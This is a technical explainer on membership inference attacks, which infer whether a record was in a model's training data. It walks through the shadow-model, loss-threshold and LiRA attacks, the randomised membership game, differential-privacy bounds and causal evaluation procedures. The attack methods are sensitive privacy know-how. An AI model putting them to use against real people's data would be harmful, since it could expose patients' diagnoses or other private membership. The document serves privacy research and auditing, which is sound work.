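# What the Randomised Privacy Game for Membership Inference Leaves Out: Interference and Distribution Shift

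## What a membership inference attack is and how its success is counted

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in the data used to train a machine-learning model. The attacker has the record (a patient's chart, a photograph, a page of text) and some access to the trained model, often only the ability to send it inputs and read the outputs. The attack then classifies the record as a member or non-member of the training data. This can harm a patient whose presence in a clinic's dataset reveals their diagnosis, but it can also settle a dispute over whether a copyrighted document was used for training.

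Membership inference is older than its use on neural networks. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that they could detect a person's presence in a mixture of many people's DNA, which led to more caution about releasing such data (Watson, Guo and colleagues, *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, 2021). Membership inference attacks are now a standard way to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. The British data-protection regulator and the American standards institute both treat them as a threat to confidentiality, according to *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021).

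### Why a low loss is a clue

A training set is a collection of records, each typically an input paired with its correct answer, such as an image and its label. A model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A classification model takes an input and returns a probability for each possible answer. The loss measures how badly the model does on one record, and is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives zero. Training adjusts the parameters, one batch of records at a time, to lower the loss on those records.

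Training lowers the loss of members directly, but it lowers the loss of non-members only as far as the learned patterns carry over to them. The resulting gap can be large or close to zero. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 categories, Watson and colleagues trained a network that labelled 94% of its training images correctly but only 37% of fresh ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figures were 99.0% and 98.9%. A gap like the one on CIFAR-100 is called overfitting, and it gives an attacker a much stronger signal of membership than the gap on MNIST does.

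### Three attacks

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) brought the attack to machine learning. An attacker has no labelled examples of how a model's outputs differ between members and non-members, because the membership of the target's training set is secret. The attacker therefore gathers or synthesises data resembling the target's training data and trains "shadow models" on it in the same way as the target (for a commercial service, by paying for the same service). Knowing which records went into each shadow model, the attacker runs members and non-members through them, labels each output "in" or "out", and trains a classifier on the labelled outputs for each category the target can predict. Given a record's true label and the target's full list of probabilities for it, the attack returns a probability that the record is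 a member. Shokri and colleagues used between 8 and 100 shadow models and tested on equal numbers of members and non-members. Against a Google-trained model that sorted shoppers into 100 types, 93.5% of the records the attack flagged were members. Against a model that predicted income from census data, the figure was 50.3%, about what guessing would give.

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that needs no shadow models. The attacker needs the record with its label, one query to the target to compute the loss, and the target's average loss over its training set, which developers often publish. If the record's loss is below that average, the attack outputs "member". It performs well for so little computation. On CIFAR-100, 87.4% of the records it flagged were members, against more than 99% for Shokri and colleagues' attack. On CIFAR-10,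 which has ten categories, the figures were 69.4% and 72 to 74%. The paper also shows that any overfitted classifier leaks membership. If the attacker flags every record that the model labels correctly, the share of members flagged is the model's accuracy on its training set, the share of non-members flagged is its accuracy on fresh data, and the difference is the overfitting gap. Models that generalise well can also leak membership, since Yeom and colleagues built a rigged training algorithm that produces such models and still reveals their members to anyone who holds a secret key.

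*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA. It returns to shadow models but uses them one record at a time. The attacker needs the labelled record, query access to the target, and a supply of data from the same population. The attacker trains many shadow models (256 in most of the experiments) on random subsets of the data, so that half of the models train on the record. Each shadow model assigns some probability p to the record's correct label, and the attacker converts it to log(p/(1−p)), a scale on which the values roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then estimates the mean and variance of one bell curve for models trained with the record and another for models trained without it. The attacker queries the target and computes how many times likelier its value is under the "with" curve than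 under the "without" curve. The attack outputs this ratio, and a ratio above a chosen threshold means "member". An offline version needs less computation because it trains only models without the record, and it measures how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member.

### Memorised or easy

All three attacks produce a membership score, a number that is higher when the record looks more like a member. Yeom and colleagues use the negative loss as the score. A record can score high either because the model has memorised it or because it is easy to classify. An ordinary photograph of a ship, much like thousands of others, will get a low loss from any competent model whether or not it was in the training set. As Watson and colleagues put it, a non-member can score high simply because its kind is over-represented in the data. By contrast, a model will rarely be confident in a wrong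 label unless the photograph was in training with that label. When Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 randomly relabelled images to a training set, those images were much easier to detect as members than typical images were.

Watson and colleagues proposed subtracting out each record's difficulty. The attacker trains one or more reference models on other data from the same population, scores the record on them, and takes the difference between the target's score and the reference average. An easy non-member scores high on both the target and the references, so the difference is close to zero. LiRA does something similar with whole distributions instead of averages. In both methods, a score is evidence of membership only in comparison with what it would have been had the record been left out of training. Nobody observes that comparison score for the target model itself, so the attacker has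 to estimate it.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers usually test an attack in a randomised game, where a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a member of the training set or a fresh record from the same population. An invented example with one model and twenty records, ten of them members, shows the scoring. The loss is the model's own loss on a record, and the gap is the average loss on that record among reference models trained without it, minus the model's own loss. For M7, the reference models average 2.20 and the model's loss is 0.20, so the gap is 2.00.

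| Member | Loss | Gap | Non-member | Loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | N1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| M2 | 0.04 | 1.46 | N2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| M3 | 0.05 | 0.30 | N3 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| M4 | 0.08 | 0.82 | N4 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| M5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | N5 | 0.50 | −0.08 |
| M6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | N6 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| M7 | 0.20 | 2.00 | N7 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| M8 | 0.40 | 0.35 | N8 | 1.30 | −0.05 |
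| M9 | 0.70 | 0.15 | N9 | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| M10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | N10 | 2.50 | −0.20 |

The attack of Yeom and colleagues flags a record as a member if its loss is below the ten members' average loss, which is 0.284 here. It correctly flags M1 to M7, a true positive rate (TPR) of 70%, and wrongly flags N1, N2 and N3, a false positive rate (FPR) of 30%. The attack's advantage is the TPR minus the FPR, which is 0.4 here. An advantage of 0 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

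A different threshold gives a different pair of rates. If the attacker tolerates one false alarm (FPR 10%), the best TPR is 30%; with two it is 50%, with three 70%, and with four 80%. The receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the TPR against the FPR over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The table gives 100 pairs of a member and a non-member, and the member has the lower loss in 71 of them, so the AUC is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

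These figures don't show whether the attacker can be sure about anyone. If no false alarms are allowed, the loss attack identifies no members, because the lowest loss in the table belongs to N1, an easy non-member. Carlini and colleagues found the same problem on a real CIFAR-10 model. The loss attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable. (Among the 1% with the highest loss it was always right, so it detects non-members well.) They therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a low fixed FPR such as 0.1%, which takes at least a thousand non-members to measure. They argue that average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy, because an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses on the rest has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about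 everyone, but only the first is useful to an attacker. At an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the loss attack has a TPR of 0% and LiRA has a TPR of 8.4%, although their overall accuracies are close, at 59.4% and 63.8%.

Scoring the twenty records by the gap gives a TPR of 50% with no false alarms and raises the AUC to 0.88. M7 moves to the top of the list, while M1 and M5 fall among the non-members. That seems right, because other models do almost as well on M1 and M5 without having trained on them, so there is little memorisation to find. But N9 now has the highest score of any non-member, although the plain loss attack would have ruled it out for its loss of 1.80. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) documents this side effect on real models, where calibration raises the scores of some non-members with medium or large losses, and a few high-scoring non-members are enough to sharply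 reduce the TPR at a low FPR. Calibration can even improve one average measure while worsening another. For the loss score on CIFAR-10, Watson and colleagues found that it raised the AUC from 0.676 to 0.731 but lowered the accuracy from 71% to 66%.

The table also favours the attacker by making half of the records members. In most real settings members are a small minority, so precision, the share of flagged records that really are members, is a more useful measure. If p is the proportion of members among the candidates, precision is p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1−p)·FPR). The loss attack on the twenty records has a precision of 70%, but with the same two rates and one member in ten candidates, it falls to 21%. LiRA's CIFAR-10 figures give a precision of 90% when one candidate in ten is a member and 46% when one in a hundred is. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the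 Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, require a precision of at least 95% at one in ten before they count an attack as a real threat, and they conclude that existing attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. That threshold is debatable, since revealing a 90% chance that someone attended an addiction clinic can still harm them.

An evaluator can try every threshold and report the best, but a real attacker has to fix one in advance, as Ye and colleagues point out. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, set LiRA's thresholds from shadow models alone, assumed that at most 10% of candidates were members, and attacked models trained with standard precautions against overfitting. LiRA's near-perfect precision often fell substantially, and the records it flagged at very low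 FPRs changed a good deal from one training run to the next. Large models are also harder to attack this way, because each shadow model takes as much compute to train as the target. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA on language models of up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

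### Differential privacy

An attack that fails proves little, since a better one may exist. Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that covers every possible attack at once. In words, a training procedure is differentially private if changing one record in the training set barely changes the probability of any outcome. Formally, a randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and any set R of possible outputs,

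Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ.

The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually obtain the guarantee by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

To relate this inequality to the rates above, let D contain the record in question, let D′ have some other record in its place, and let R be the set of models on which a given attack would flag the record. The left-hand probability is then the attack's TPR for that record and the right-hand one is its FPR, so the TPR is at most e^ε times the FPR, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack with an FPR of 0.1% can have a TPR of at most 0.27%. For δ = 0, Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. This bound is informative only for small ε, because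 it exceeds 1 once ε passes about 0.7. The TPR bound can remain informative at larger ε, but at ε = 8 and an FPR of 0.1% it also exceeds 100% and is uninformative. Both derivations compare two training sets that are identical except for one record.

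## The membership game, step by step

Shokri and colleagues introduced their attack without defining a game. They counted an attack as successful if it correctly determined whether a record was in the training set. This was enough for one set of experiments, but it left open who picks the record, what the attacker knows about the rest of the training data, and whether the result describes one model or the procedure that produced it. Researchers who settle these points differently can report very different numbers for the same attack.

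Cryptographers have long used games to settle points like these. In a standard test of an encryption scheme, an adversary submits two messages, a challenger flips a coin to choose which one to encrypt, and the adversary guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no adversary does noticeably better than chance. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) survey such games in machine learning in *SoK* and trace the first to Wu and colleagues' 2016 work on attribute inference, in which an attacker guesses a hidden field of a record, such as a patient's genotype. Yeom and colleagues wrote the membership version a year later.

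### The game line by line

The game needs a population D (the probability distribution that records come from), a training algorithm T and a training-set size n. It runs as follows in the notation of Salem and colleagues.

1. The challenger draws n records independently from D. They form the training set S.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin b.
3. If b = 0, the challenger picks one of the n training records at random and calls it z. If b = 1, the challenger draws a new record z from D.
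4. The challenger trains a model θ on S.
5. The adversary receives z, θ, T, D and n, and guesses b.

The adversary wins if the guess is right. Each round is equally likely to show a member or a non-member, so the chance of winning is ½·TPR + ½·(1 − FPR). Yeom and colleagues define the advantage as twice that chance minus 1, which equals TPR − FPR. An advantage of 0.4 means winning 70% of the time.

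The probability is taken over the training set, the training algorithm's randomness, the coin and the choice of z. The advantage is therefore a property of the training algorithm, the population and the attack together, not of a single trained model. The adversary gets D because real attackers often hold similar data and train shadow models on it. Most games also put no limit on the adversary's computation, so a bound proved for them holds however many shadow models the attacker trains.

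Salem and colleagues also give a second version of the game. The challenger draws n − 1 records from D, then two more, z₀ and z₁. The coin decides which of the two joins the training set, whereas in the first version it decides which record the adversary sees. Here the adversary always sees z₀. The two versions are equivalent because the coin, the model and the record shown have the same joint distribution in both. The second version is closer to differential privacy, because its two possible training sets differ in one record, and it makes the proof of the privacy bound below much shorter.

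### Why the non-member is a fresh draw

Any useful model reveals things about people outside its training set. If a model links a visible trait to a genetic risk, an attacker can infer the risk of anybody with that trait, whether or not that person's data went into training. Shokri and colleagues therefore set out to measure what a model reveals about people in its training set beyond what it reveals about an arbitrary person from the same population. In the game, the fresh draw from D represents that arbitrary person.

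The fresh draw also makes the record useless as a clue on its own. Take any possible record value z. Every training record came from D, so a randomly chosen training record equals z with probability D(z). A fresh draw from D equals z with probability D(z) too. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the coin chose a member, given z alone, is

½·D(z) / (½·D(z) + ½·D(z)) = ½.

Yeom and colleagues conclude that if an attack scores above zero in this game, its advantage must come from the model θ.

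The fresh draw may happen to match a training record, and the adversary gets no credit for calling it a member. If μ is the probability of such a match, the highest possible advantage is 1 − μ. With 1,000 equally likely records and a training set of 100, μ is about 9.5%, so even an adversary who could read the whole training set would reach an advantage of only 0.905. For detailed records from a large population, μ is tiny.

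Carlini and colleagues remove this oddity from their game by drawing non-members from D with the training set excluded, and so does *MACE* (2020), a framework for measuring membership privacy in generative models. Yeom and colleagues warned against this in their original paper and again in the journal version, *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms* (2020), because the adversary can then gain an advantage from knowing which records were likely to be drawn into S.

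Salem and colleagues give an example that shows how large the gain can be. Half of a population shares one identical record, x₀ (say, a health questionnaire with "no" for every answer), and the other half is spread evenly over many other values. The adversary ignores the model and guesses "member" exactly when the record is x₀. Members are x₀ half of the time, so the TPR is 50%. In the original game, non-members are fresh draws from the same population, so the FPR is also 50% and the advantage is zero. If non-members must instead come from outside the training set, a non-member can be x₀ only if none of the n training records was x₀, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten training records, the FPR is at most 0.1% and the advantage is above 0.499.

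Salem and colleagues count this choice among the less important ones for a given threat, and it makes almost no difference when almost every record is distinct. It matters for data with many repeats, such as short text strings or tables with a few coarse columns. Most evaluators split a finite dataset at random, which is safe because each copy of a repeated record is equally likely to land on either side. Problems arise if they then delete from the test half every record that also appears in the training half. Removing duplicates before the split, as some evaluators do, is safer.

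### What each choice fixes

Salem and colleagues break a privacy game into parts that a designer can set separately. The first is who picks the tested record. If the challenger draws it at random, the advantage measures the average person's risk. If the record is a fixed input to the game, the advantage measures that one person's risk. If the adversary picks it, the advantage measures the risk to the most exposed person the adversary can find. The other training records can be chosen in the same three ways. For example, an adversary who supplies part of the training data can plant records that make the model leak more about others.

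When the game fixes the record, the record's membership in the training set must still depend on the coin. If membership were fixed too, an adversary that always gave the same answer could be right every time, and no bound on all adversaries could hold.

The game also specifies the adversary's access to the model. A white-box adversary can inspect the model's parameters. A black-box adversary can only send inputs and read the outputs, and the designer may cap the number of queries or return only the top label. The right setting depends on how the developer will release the model. If it ships in a phone app, anyone who can extract the parameters can inspect them, which isn't the case if it runs on a cloud service. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, assume a stronger adversary who sees the model after every training step.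 They report trying and failing to obtain tighter bounds for an adversary who sees only the final model.

Finally, the designer has to specify the baseline, which is the success rate of the best adversary who never sees the model. A 90% success rate is a large improvement on a 50% baseline but no improvement on a 90% baseline. The general form of advantage is (success − baseline) / (1 − baseline). With a fair coin the baseline is ½, and the formula reduces to that of Yeom and colleagues.

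### Fixed records, fixed models and stronger adversaries

Ye and colleagues vary the game by changing which random choices the challenger repeats in each round. This gives four games, the first of which is essentially Yeom's. The table adds three more from the survey by Salem and colleagues.

| Game | Tested record | Other training records | What still varies between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model and record | Fresh draw | Fresh draws | Everything |
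| Fixed model | Fresh draw | Fixed | The record and the coin |
| Fixed record | Fixed | Fresh draws | The other records, the training randomness and the coin |
| Fixed record and dataset | Fixed | Fixed | The training randomness and the coin |
| Adversary-chosen record | Adversary's choice | Fresh draws | The other records, the training randomness and the coin |
| Strong adversary | One of two fixed records | Fixed, and known to the adversary | The training randomness and the coin |
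| DP distinguishing | One of two that the adversary picks | Adversary's choice | The training randomness and the coin |

The fixed-model game suits an auditor who has one released model. The fixed-record game suits a patient deciding whether to let a hospital train a model on their chart, because it averages over the other patients who might be in the data. Ye and colleagues stress that all four games measure some kind of leakage, but results from different games are not comparable.

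Yeom's advantage is the average of the fixed-record advantages over the population, so it can be small while a few people are completely exposed. Suppose one record in a hundred is an outlier, and an adversary can always tell whether a model was trained on it, while the other 99 leak nothing. The average game yields an advantage of 0.01, which looks safe. The fixed-record game yields 1 for an outlier and 0 for every other record, and an adversary who may choose the record will choose an outlier and score 1.

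In the strong-adversary game, the adversary knows all n − 1 other training records and both candidates for the last place, and has to learn only which candidate the challenger used. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) objects that this is a poor picture of a real attack, because nobody has this much knowledge and because the coin changes the model, whereas a real developer trains once and membership is then a fact about each record. The second objection does not apply equally to the rewritten version of Yeom's game. The coin also decides what goes into training there, but both candidates are fresh draws from D, so the distribution of models is the same for either coin result unless one also knows the record. In the strong-adversary game the two candidates are fixed, so the model alone can reveal the coin.

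The DP distinguishing game lets the adversary choose the other n − 1 records as well as the two candidates. This game restates the definition of differential privacy. Any adversary who wins Yeom's game can win this one with the same advantage, by drawing all the records from D and then playing as before. Security in the DP game therefore implies security in Yeom's. Salem and colleagues prove that the converse is false, and the population with rare outliers illustrates why.

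Some of these games compare a model trained with the record to one trained without it, while others swap the record for another, which keeps the training set the same size. Salem and colleagues think the difference rarely matters for attacks, because training sets are large and models don't reveal how many records they were trained on. It does matter for privacy guarantees, because swapping a record amounts to removing one and adding another. An algorithm that satisfies the add-or-remove form of differential privacy at ε (with δ = 0) is therefore only guaranteed to satisfy the swap form at 2ε. The definition in the previous section and the bound below use the swap form.

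Other variants change what counts as one target. In a user-level game, the challenger includes or leaves out everything that one person contributed, which is closer to what privacy law protects. This game is also easier for the adversary, who has many records to look for instead of one.

### When members are rare

A fair coin makes half of the candidates members. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) replace it with one that picks a member with probability p. Their example is an epidemic in which the training set holds the patients admitted to one hospital and the non-members are the rest of the city. They also think the analogy with encryption fails here, because an encryption game treats its two messages alike, but exposure as a member usually harms a person more than exposure as a non-member.

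As the previous section showed, precision falls as p falls, even if the TPR and FPR stay the same. The odds that a flagged record is a member equal the prior odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. An attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1% therefore multiplies the odds by ten. If half the candidates are members, the odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, a precision of 91%. If one in ten is a member, the odds go from 1:9 to 10:9, a precision of 53%. If one in a hundred is, the odds go from 1:99 to 10:99, a precision of 9%.

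The 95% precision threshold that Jebreel and colleagues apply when one record in ten is a member is therefore demanding. Raising the odds of membership from 1:9 to 19:1 requires a TPR at least 171 times the FPR, which is 17.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. In their review, 16 of 61 pairs of an attack and a dataset (26%) met the threshold. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping histories, LiRA had a TPR of 4.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. Its precision was 98% at even odds but only 82% at one member in ten, so it failed. On Texas-100, a set of hospital stays, its TPR was 33.2% at the same FPR, and it passed.

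The figure of 16 could be too high or too low. Some of the 61 pairs failed only because the original paper didn't report the rates needed to compute precision. Jebreel and colleagues also passed any attack with no measured false alarms, since zero false alarms give a precision of 100% whatever the prior. One of those attacks had identified a single member of MNIST, and another had found about three members of CIFAR-100.

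The true FPR can also be above zero when the measured FPR is zero. If an attack raises no false alarms on 1,000 non-members, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). With a TPR of 1% and one member in ten, precision could then be as low as 27%. When Jebreel and Sánchez set LiRA's threshold using the target model's own results, they measured an FPR of zero and perfect precision at every prior. They attribute this to fitting the threshold too closely to that one model.

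Attackers can also adapt to a low prior. Jayaraman and colleagues designed an attack, Merlin, that adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the model's loss rises. Training tends to leave a member near a local minimum of the loss, so almost any change raises its loss, while a non-member's loss is about as likely to fall as to rise. Their second attack, Morgan, flags a record only if it passes Merlin's test and its loss lies between two limits. The lower limit excludes records with extremely low loss, which look like local minima whether or not they were in the training data.

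On an enlarged version of the shopping data, Morgan had a precision of 98.0% at even odds and 97.5% with ten non-members for every member. The loss attack of Yeom and colleagues, with its threshold tuned for precision, reached only 73% at even odds. On a set of news articles, Morgan's precision fell from 100% to 93%. The networks classified all of their training data correctly but only 71% and 84% of fresh data, which favours the attacker. Still, the results show that a skewed prior alone does not defeat a membership attack designed to identify a few members with high confidence.

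The fair coin is still useful for proving privacy bounds. The earlier attack, with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, has an advantage of 0.09 under the fair coin. If only one candidate in ten is a member, the attack is right 90.1% of the time, but always answering "non-member" is right 90% of the time, so the general formula gives an advantage of 0.01. Cherubin and colleagues build on a theorem that the best adversary's advantage is largest when the prior puts equal weight on two candidates. A bound proved for the fair coin therefore covers every other prior. Advantage is a sensible measure for someone who wants to limit how much a model can reveal, but someone about to act on a particular accusation needs to know the attack's precision.

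### What differential privacy guarantees in the game

Humphries and colleagues prove a tighter bound on the advantage than the e^ε − 1 of Yeom and colleagues:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

The proof starts in the strong-adversary game. Fix the n − 1 other records and the two candidates z₀ and z₁, and call it a hit when the adversary says "z₀" and the challenger did train on z₀. The two possible training sets differ in one record, so the inequality from the previous section applies:

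TPR ≤ e^ε·FPR + δ.

The definition works in both directions, so apply it again with the two training sets exchanged, this time to the models on which the adversary says "z₁":

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε·(1 − TPR) + δ.

Let A be the advantage, TPR − FPR. Adding the two lines gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε·(1 − A) + 2δ. Collecting the terms in A gives A·(e^ε + 1) ≤ e^ε − 1 + 2δ, which is the bound.

The bound for the strong adversary also applies to Yeom's game. In the second version of that game, the challenger draws n − 1 records and two candidates, and the coin decides which candidate to train on. For each possible outcome of the draws, the bound holds even for an adversary who sees all of the records, so it also holds for Yeom's adversary, who sees only z₀. The advantage in Yeom's game is the average over these outcomes, so it satisfies the same bound.

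The table gives the bound for δ = 0. A typical δ of 0.00001 would not change the values at this precision. The middle column is an earlier bound, 1 − e^(−ε), by Erlingsson and colleagues.

| ε | Yeom and colleagues | Erlingsson and colleagues | Humphries and colleagues | Highest chance of winning under the last bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.632 | 0.462 | 73.1% |
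| 10 | 22,025 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 99.995% |

At ε = 0.1 the adversary can barely beat a coin toss. At ε = 1 the adversary can win at most 73% of the time, which is still a meaningful limit but would hardly reassure a patient. At ε = 10 the guarantee rules out almost nothing. An attack on a model trained at ε = 10 may still fail, and Humphries and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which known attacks did poorly at large values of ε. In that range the evidence for safety is that particular attacks have failed, because the theorem no longer provides any.

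For the strong adversary, no better bound is possible from ε alone. Suppose a "training algorithm" publishes a single bit stating which of two candidates was in its data, and the bit is wrong with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). This algorithm satisfies differential privacy at exactly ε, and an adversary who guesses according to the bit reaches the bound. Real training algorithms publish output that is much less useful to the attacker, so the attacker's success against a specific algorithm may be far below the bound. Cherubin and colleagues make use of this by analysing DP-SGD, the standard private training method, directly rather than through ε.

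The first inequality in the proof also limits precision. When δ = 0, the ratio TPR/FPR is at most e^ε, so a positive guess multiplies the odds of membership by at most that factor. At ε = 1, a positive guess can raise a candidate's probability of membership from 10% to at most 23%.

Jayaraman and colleagues use a similar bound to argue that advantage can exaggerate the danger. With ε = 5, an FPR of 1% and a hundred non-members for every member, the advantage could be as high as 0.98 while precision stays just under 50%. Such an attack could still raise a flagged candidate's chance of being a member from about 1% to about 50%, so their comparison of that precision to a coin toss understates the risk. This is a serious leak for someone whose membership would reveal a diagnosis.

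### Two assumptions

The argument relies on the training records being independent, which allows the challenger to draw the other n − 1 records without regard to whether z₀ or z₁ will join them. If the training set instead consists of relatives, or of patients from one unknown clinic, learning that z₀ is a member also gives information about who the other members are. The worlds with and without z₀ in the training set then differ in many records, while ε limits the effect of changing one. Humphries and colleagues defined a separate game for this case, in which the training set comes from one of several sub-populations.

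The earlier result that the record alone gives no clue about membership requires only that a randomly chosen member and a non-member have the same distribution. It does not require independence.

Both results need the second assumption, that members and non-members come from the same population. If the non-members come from a different hospital or a later year, some records are more likely under one outcome of the coin than the other, and the adversary can guess better than chance without looking at the model. Differential privacy does not prevent this. Even with ε = 0, where the model carries no information about its training data, the adversary's advantage could be anywhere up to 1.

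## Three ways of running the game, and what each measures

Estimating the probability that the membership game defines takes many rounds, each with a newly trained model. This is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model, so evaluators have turned to procedures that require less training. *Membership Inference Attacks from Causal Principles* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026; later retitled *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*) describes three procedures and works out what each one measures.

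### The procedures side by side

For every test record, each procedure produces the record X, a label A (1 for a member, 0 for a non-member) and a membership score Y. In the table, n is the number of test records, D is a base dataset that always goes into training, and the target population is the population of records for which the evaluator wants to measure memorisation.

| Step | Multi-run | One-run | Zero-run |
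|---|---|---|---|
| Get test records | Draw n records from the target population | Draw n records from the target population | Take some known members and some known non-members |
| Decide membership | Flip a fair coin for each record | Flip a fair coin for each record | Set A = 1 for the known members and A = 0 for the rest |
| Train | For each record, train a separate model on D, adding the record if its coin says "member" | Train one model on D plus every record whose coin says "member" | Train nothing, because the model already exists |
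| Score | Score each record on its own model | Score every record on the one model | Score every record on the existing model |
| Training runs | n | 1 | 0 |

Multi-run evaluation is closest to the game. For each record, the evaluator plays one round of the version that adds the record or leaves it out. This differs from the game of Yeom and colleagues in two small ways. Their challenger draws a new training set every round, while D stays the same here, so the result describes models trained on this particular D. The evaluator also keeps the score instead of asking for a guess, and can try every threshold afterwards.

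In one-run evaluation, the evaluator still draws the records at random and flips a coin for each, as in the game, but trains only once, on about half of the test records together. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) introduced the procedure to check claims of differential privacy, because the usual checks need hundreds of training runs. The evaluator must control what goes into training, so an outsider can use the procedure only if the developer cooperates.

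Zero-run evaluation skips the coin flips that assign membership in the game. The evaluator receives a finished model and has to find records whose membership is already settled. For a language model, the members might be Wikipedia articles from before the training cutoff, and the non-members articles that appeared after the model's release, so membership depends on publication date rather than chance. The method is popular for commercial language models because it requires no cooperation beyond access to the model.

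### One record, two scores

To compare the procedures, Even and colleagues borrow a framework that statisticians use for medical trials. Suppose a patient with a headache takes a pill and feels better two hours later. The pill's effect is the difference between how the patient feels then and how the same patient would have felt without it. These two values are called potential outcomes. Statisticians can observe only the first, so they estimate the average difference over many patients.

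For membership inference, the treatment is inclusion in the training set and the outcome is the membership score. Each record has two potential scores, Y(1) if the model trains on it and Y(0) if it does not. Even and colleagues call the difference between them memorisation. Any one model provides only one of the two scores, and the calibration methods described earlier, including LiRA, estimate the missing one from other models.

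Unlike a doctor, an evaluator can train again without the record. But training is random, so the two models also differ for reasons unrelated to the record. Comparing a single pair therefore gives a noisy estimate of the record's effect.

This invented population has six records, three easy and three hard. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The table lists both potential scores for each record, though an evaluator with a single model would see only one of them.

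| Record | Y(1), if included | Y(0), if left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Easy 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Easy 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Hard 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Hard 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Hard 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The causal membership advantage is the average difference over the target population:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

The causal advantage is 0.30 for these six records. In the previous sections, "advantage" meant the TPR minus the FPR. The two definitions agree when the score is the attack's verdict, 1 for "member" and 0 for "non-member", because the average verdict is then the TPR on members and the FPR on non-members. With a graded score, the causal advantage is in the units of the score.

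The other measures have causal versions too. For a threshold c, the causal TPR is the probability that Y(1) is at least c, and the causal FPR is the probability that Y(0) is at least c, both over the same target population. With c = 0.65, five of the six records score at least c when included and three do when left out, so the causal TPR is 83% and the causal FPR is 50%. The causal ROC curve and AUC follow from these two rates in the usual way. To find the causal TPR at a fixed FPR, the evaluator sets the threshold so that the chosen share of Y(0) scores is at or above it, then calculates the share of Y(1) scores at or above it.

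The causal AUC of the six records is 0.75, because Y(1) is larger in 27 of the 36 pairs made of one record's Y(1) and one record's Y(0). Training raises the scores of all six records, but the AUC is below 1 because it compares scores across records, and an easy record left out of training can still outscore a hard record that was included. The share of records whose own score rises would measure memorisation more directly, but Even and colleagues point out that this requires seeing both scores of the same record, so their procedures cannot estimate it.

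### What a trial needs

A drug trial can recover an average effect from one outcome per patient if it meets three conditions.

One assumption is that a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own treatment. This is reasonable for a headache pill but not for a vaccine, because vaccinating some people also protects their neighbours. The comparison then no longer shows how well people would do if nobody had the vaccine, because the unvaccinated group does better than that. Statisticians call this interference.

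Treatment also has to be unrelated to how the patient would have fared, which a coin flip ensures. If doctors choose instead, they may give the drug to the sickest patients, and this confounding can make a good drug look harmful. It is sometimes enough for treatment to be as good as random among patients with the same recorded features, such as age and severity, which is a weaker condition.

The last condition is overlap, which means every kind of patient could have ended up in either group. If no doctor prescribes the drug to pregnant women, the data contain no information about its effect on them, however many other patients there are.

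Multi-run evaluation meets all three conditions by design, so it corresponds to an ordinary randomised trial. Each test record has its own model, which is trained on no other test record, and a coin flip determines whether the training data includes that record.

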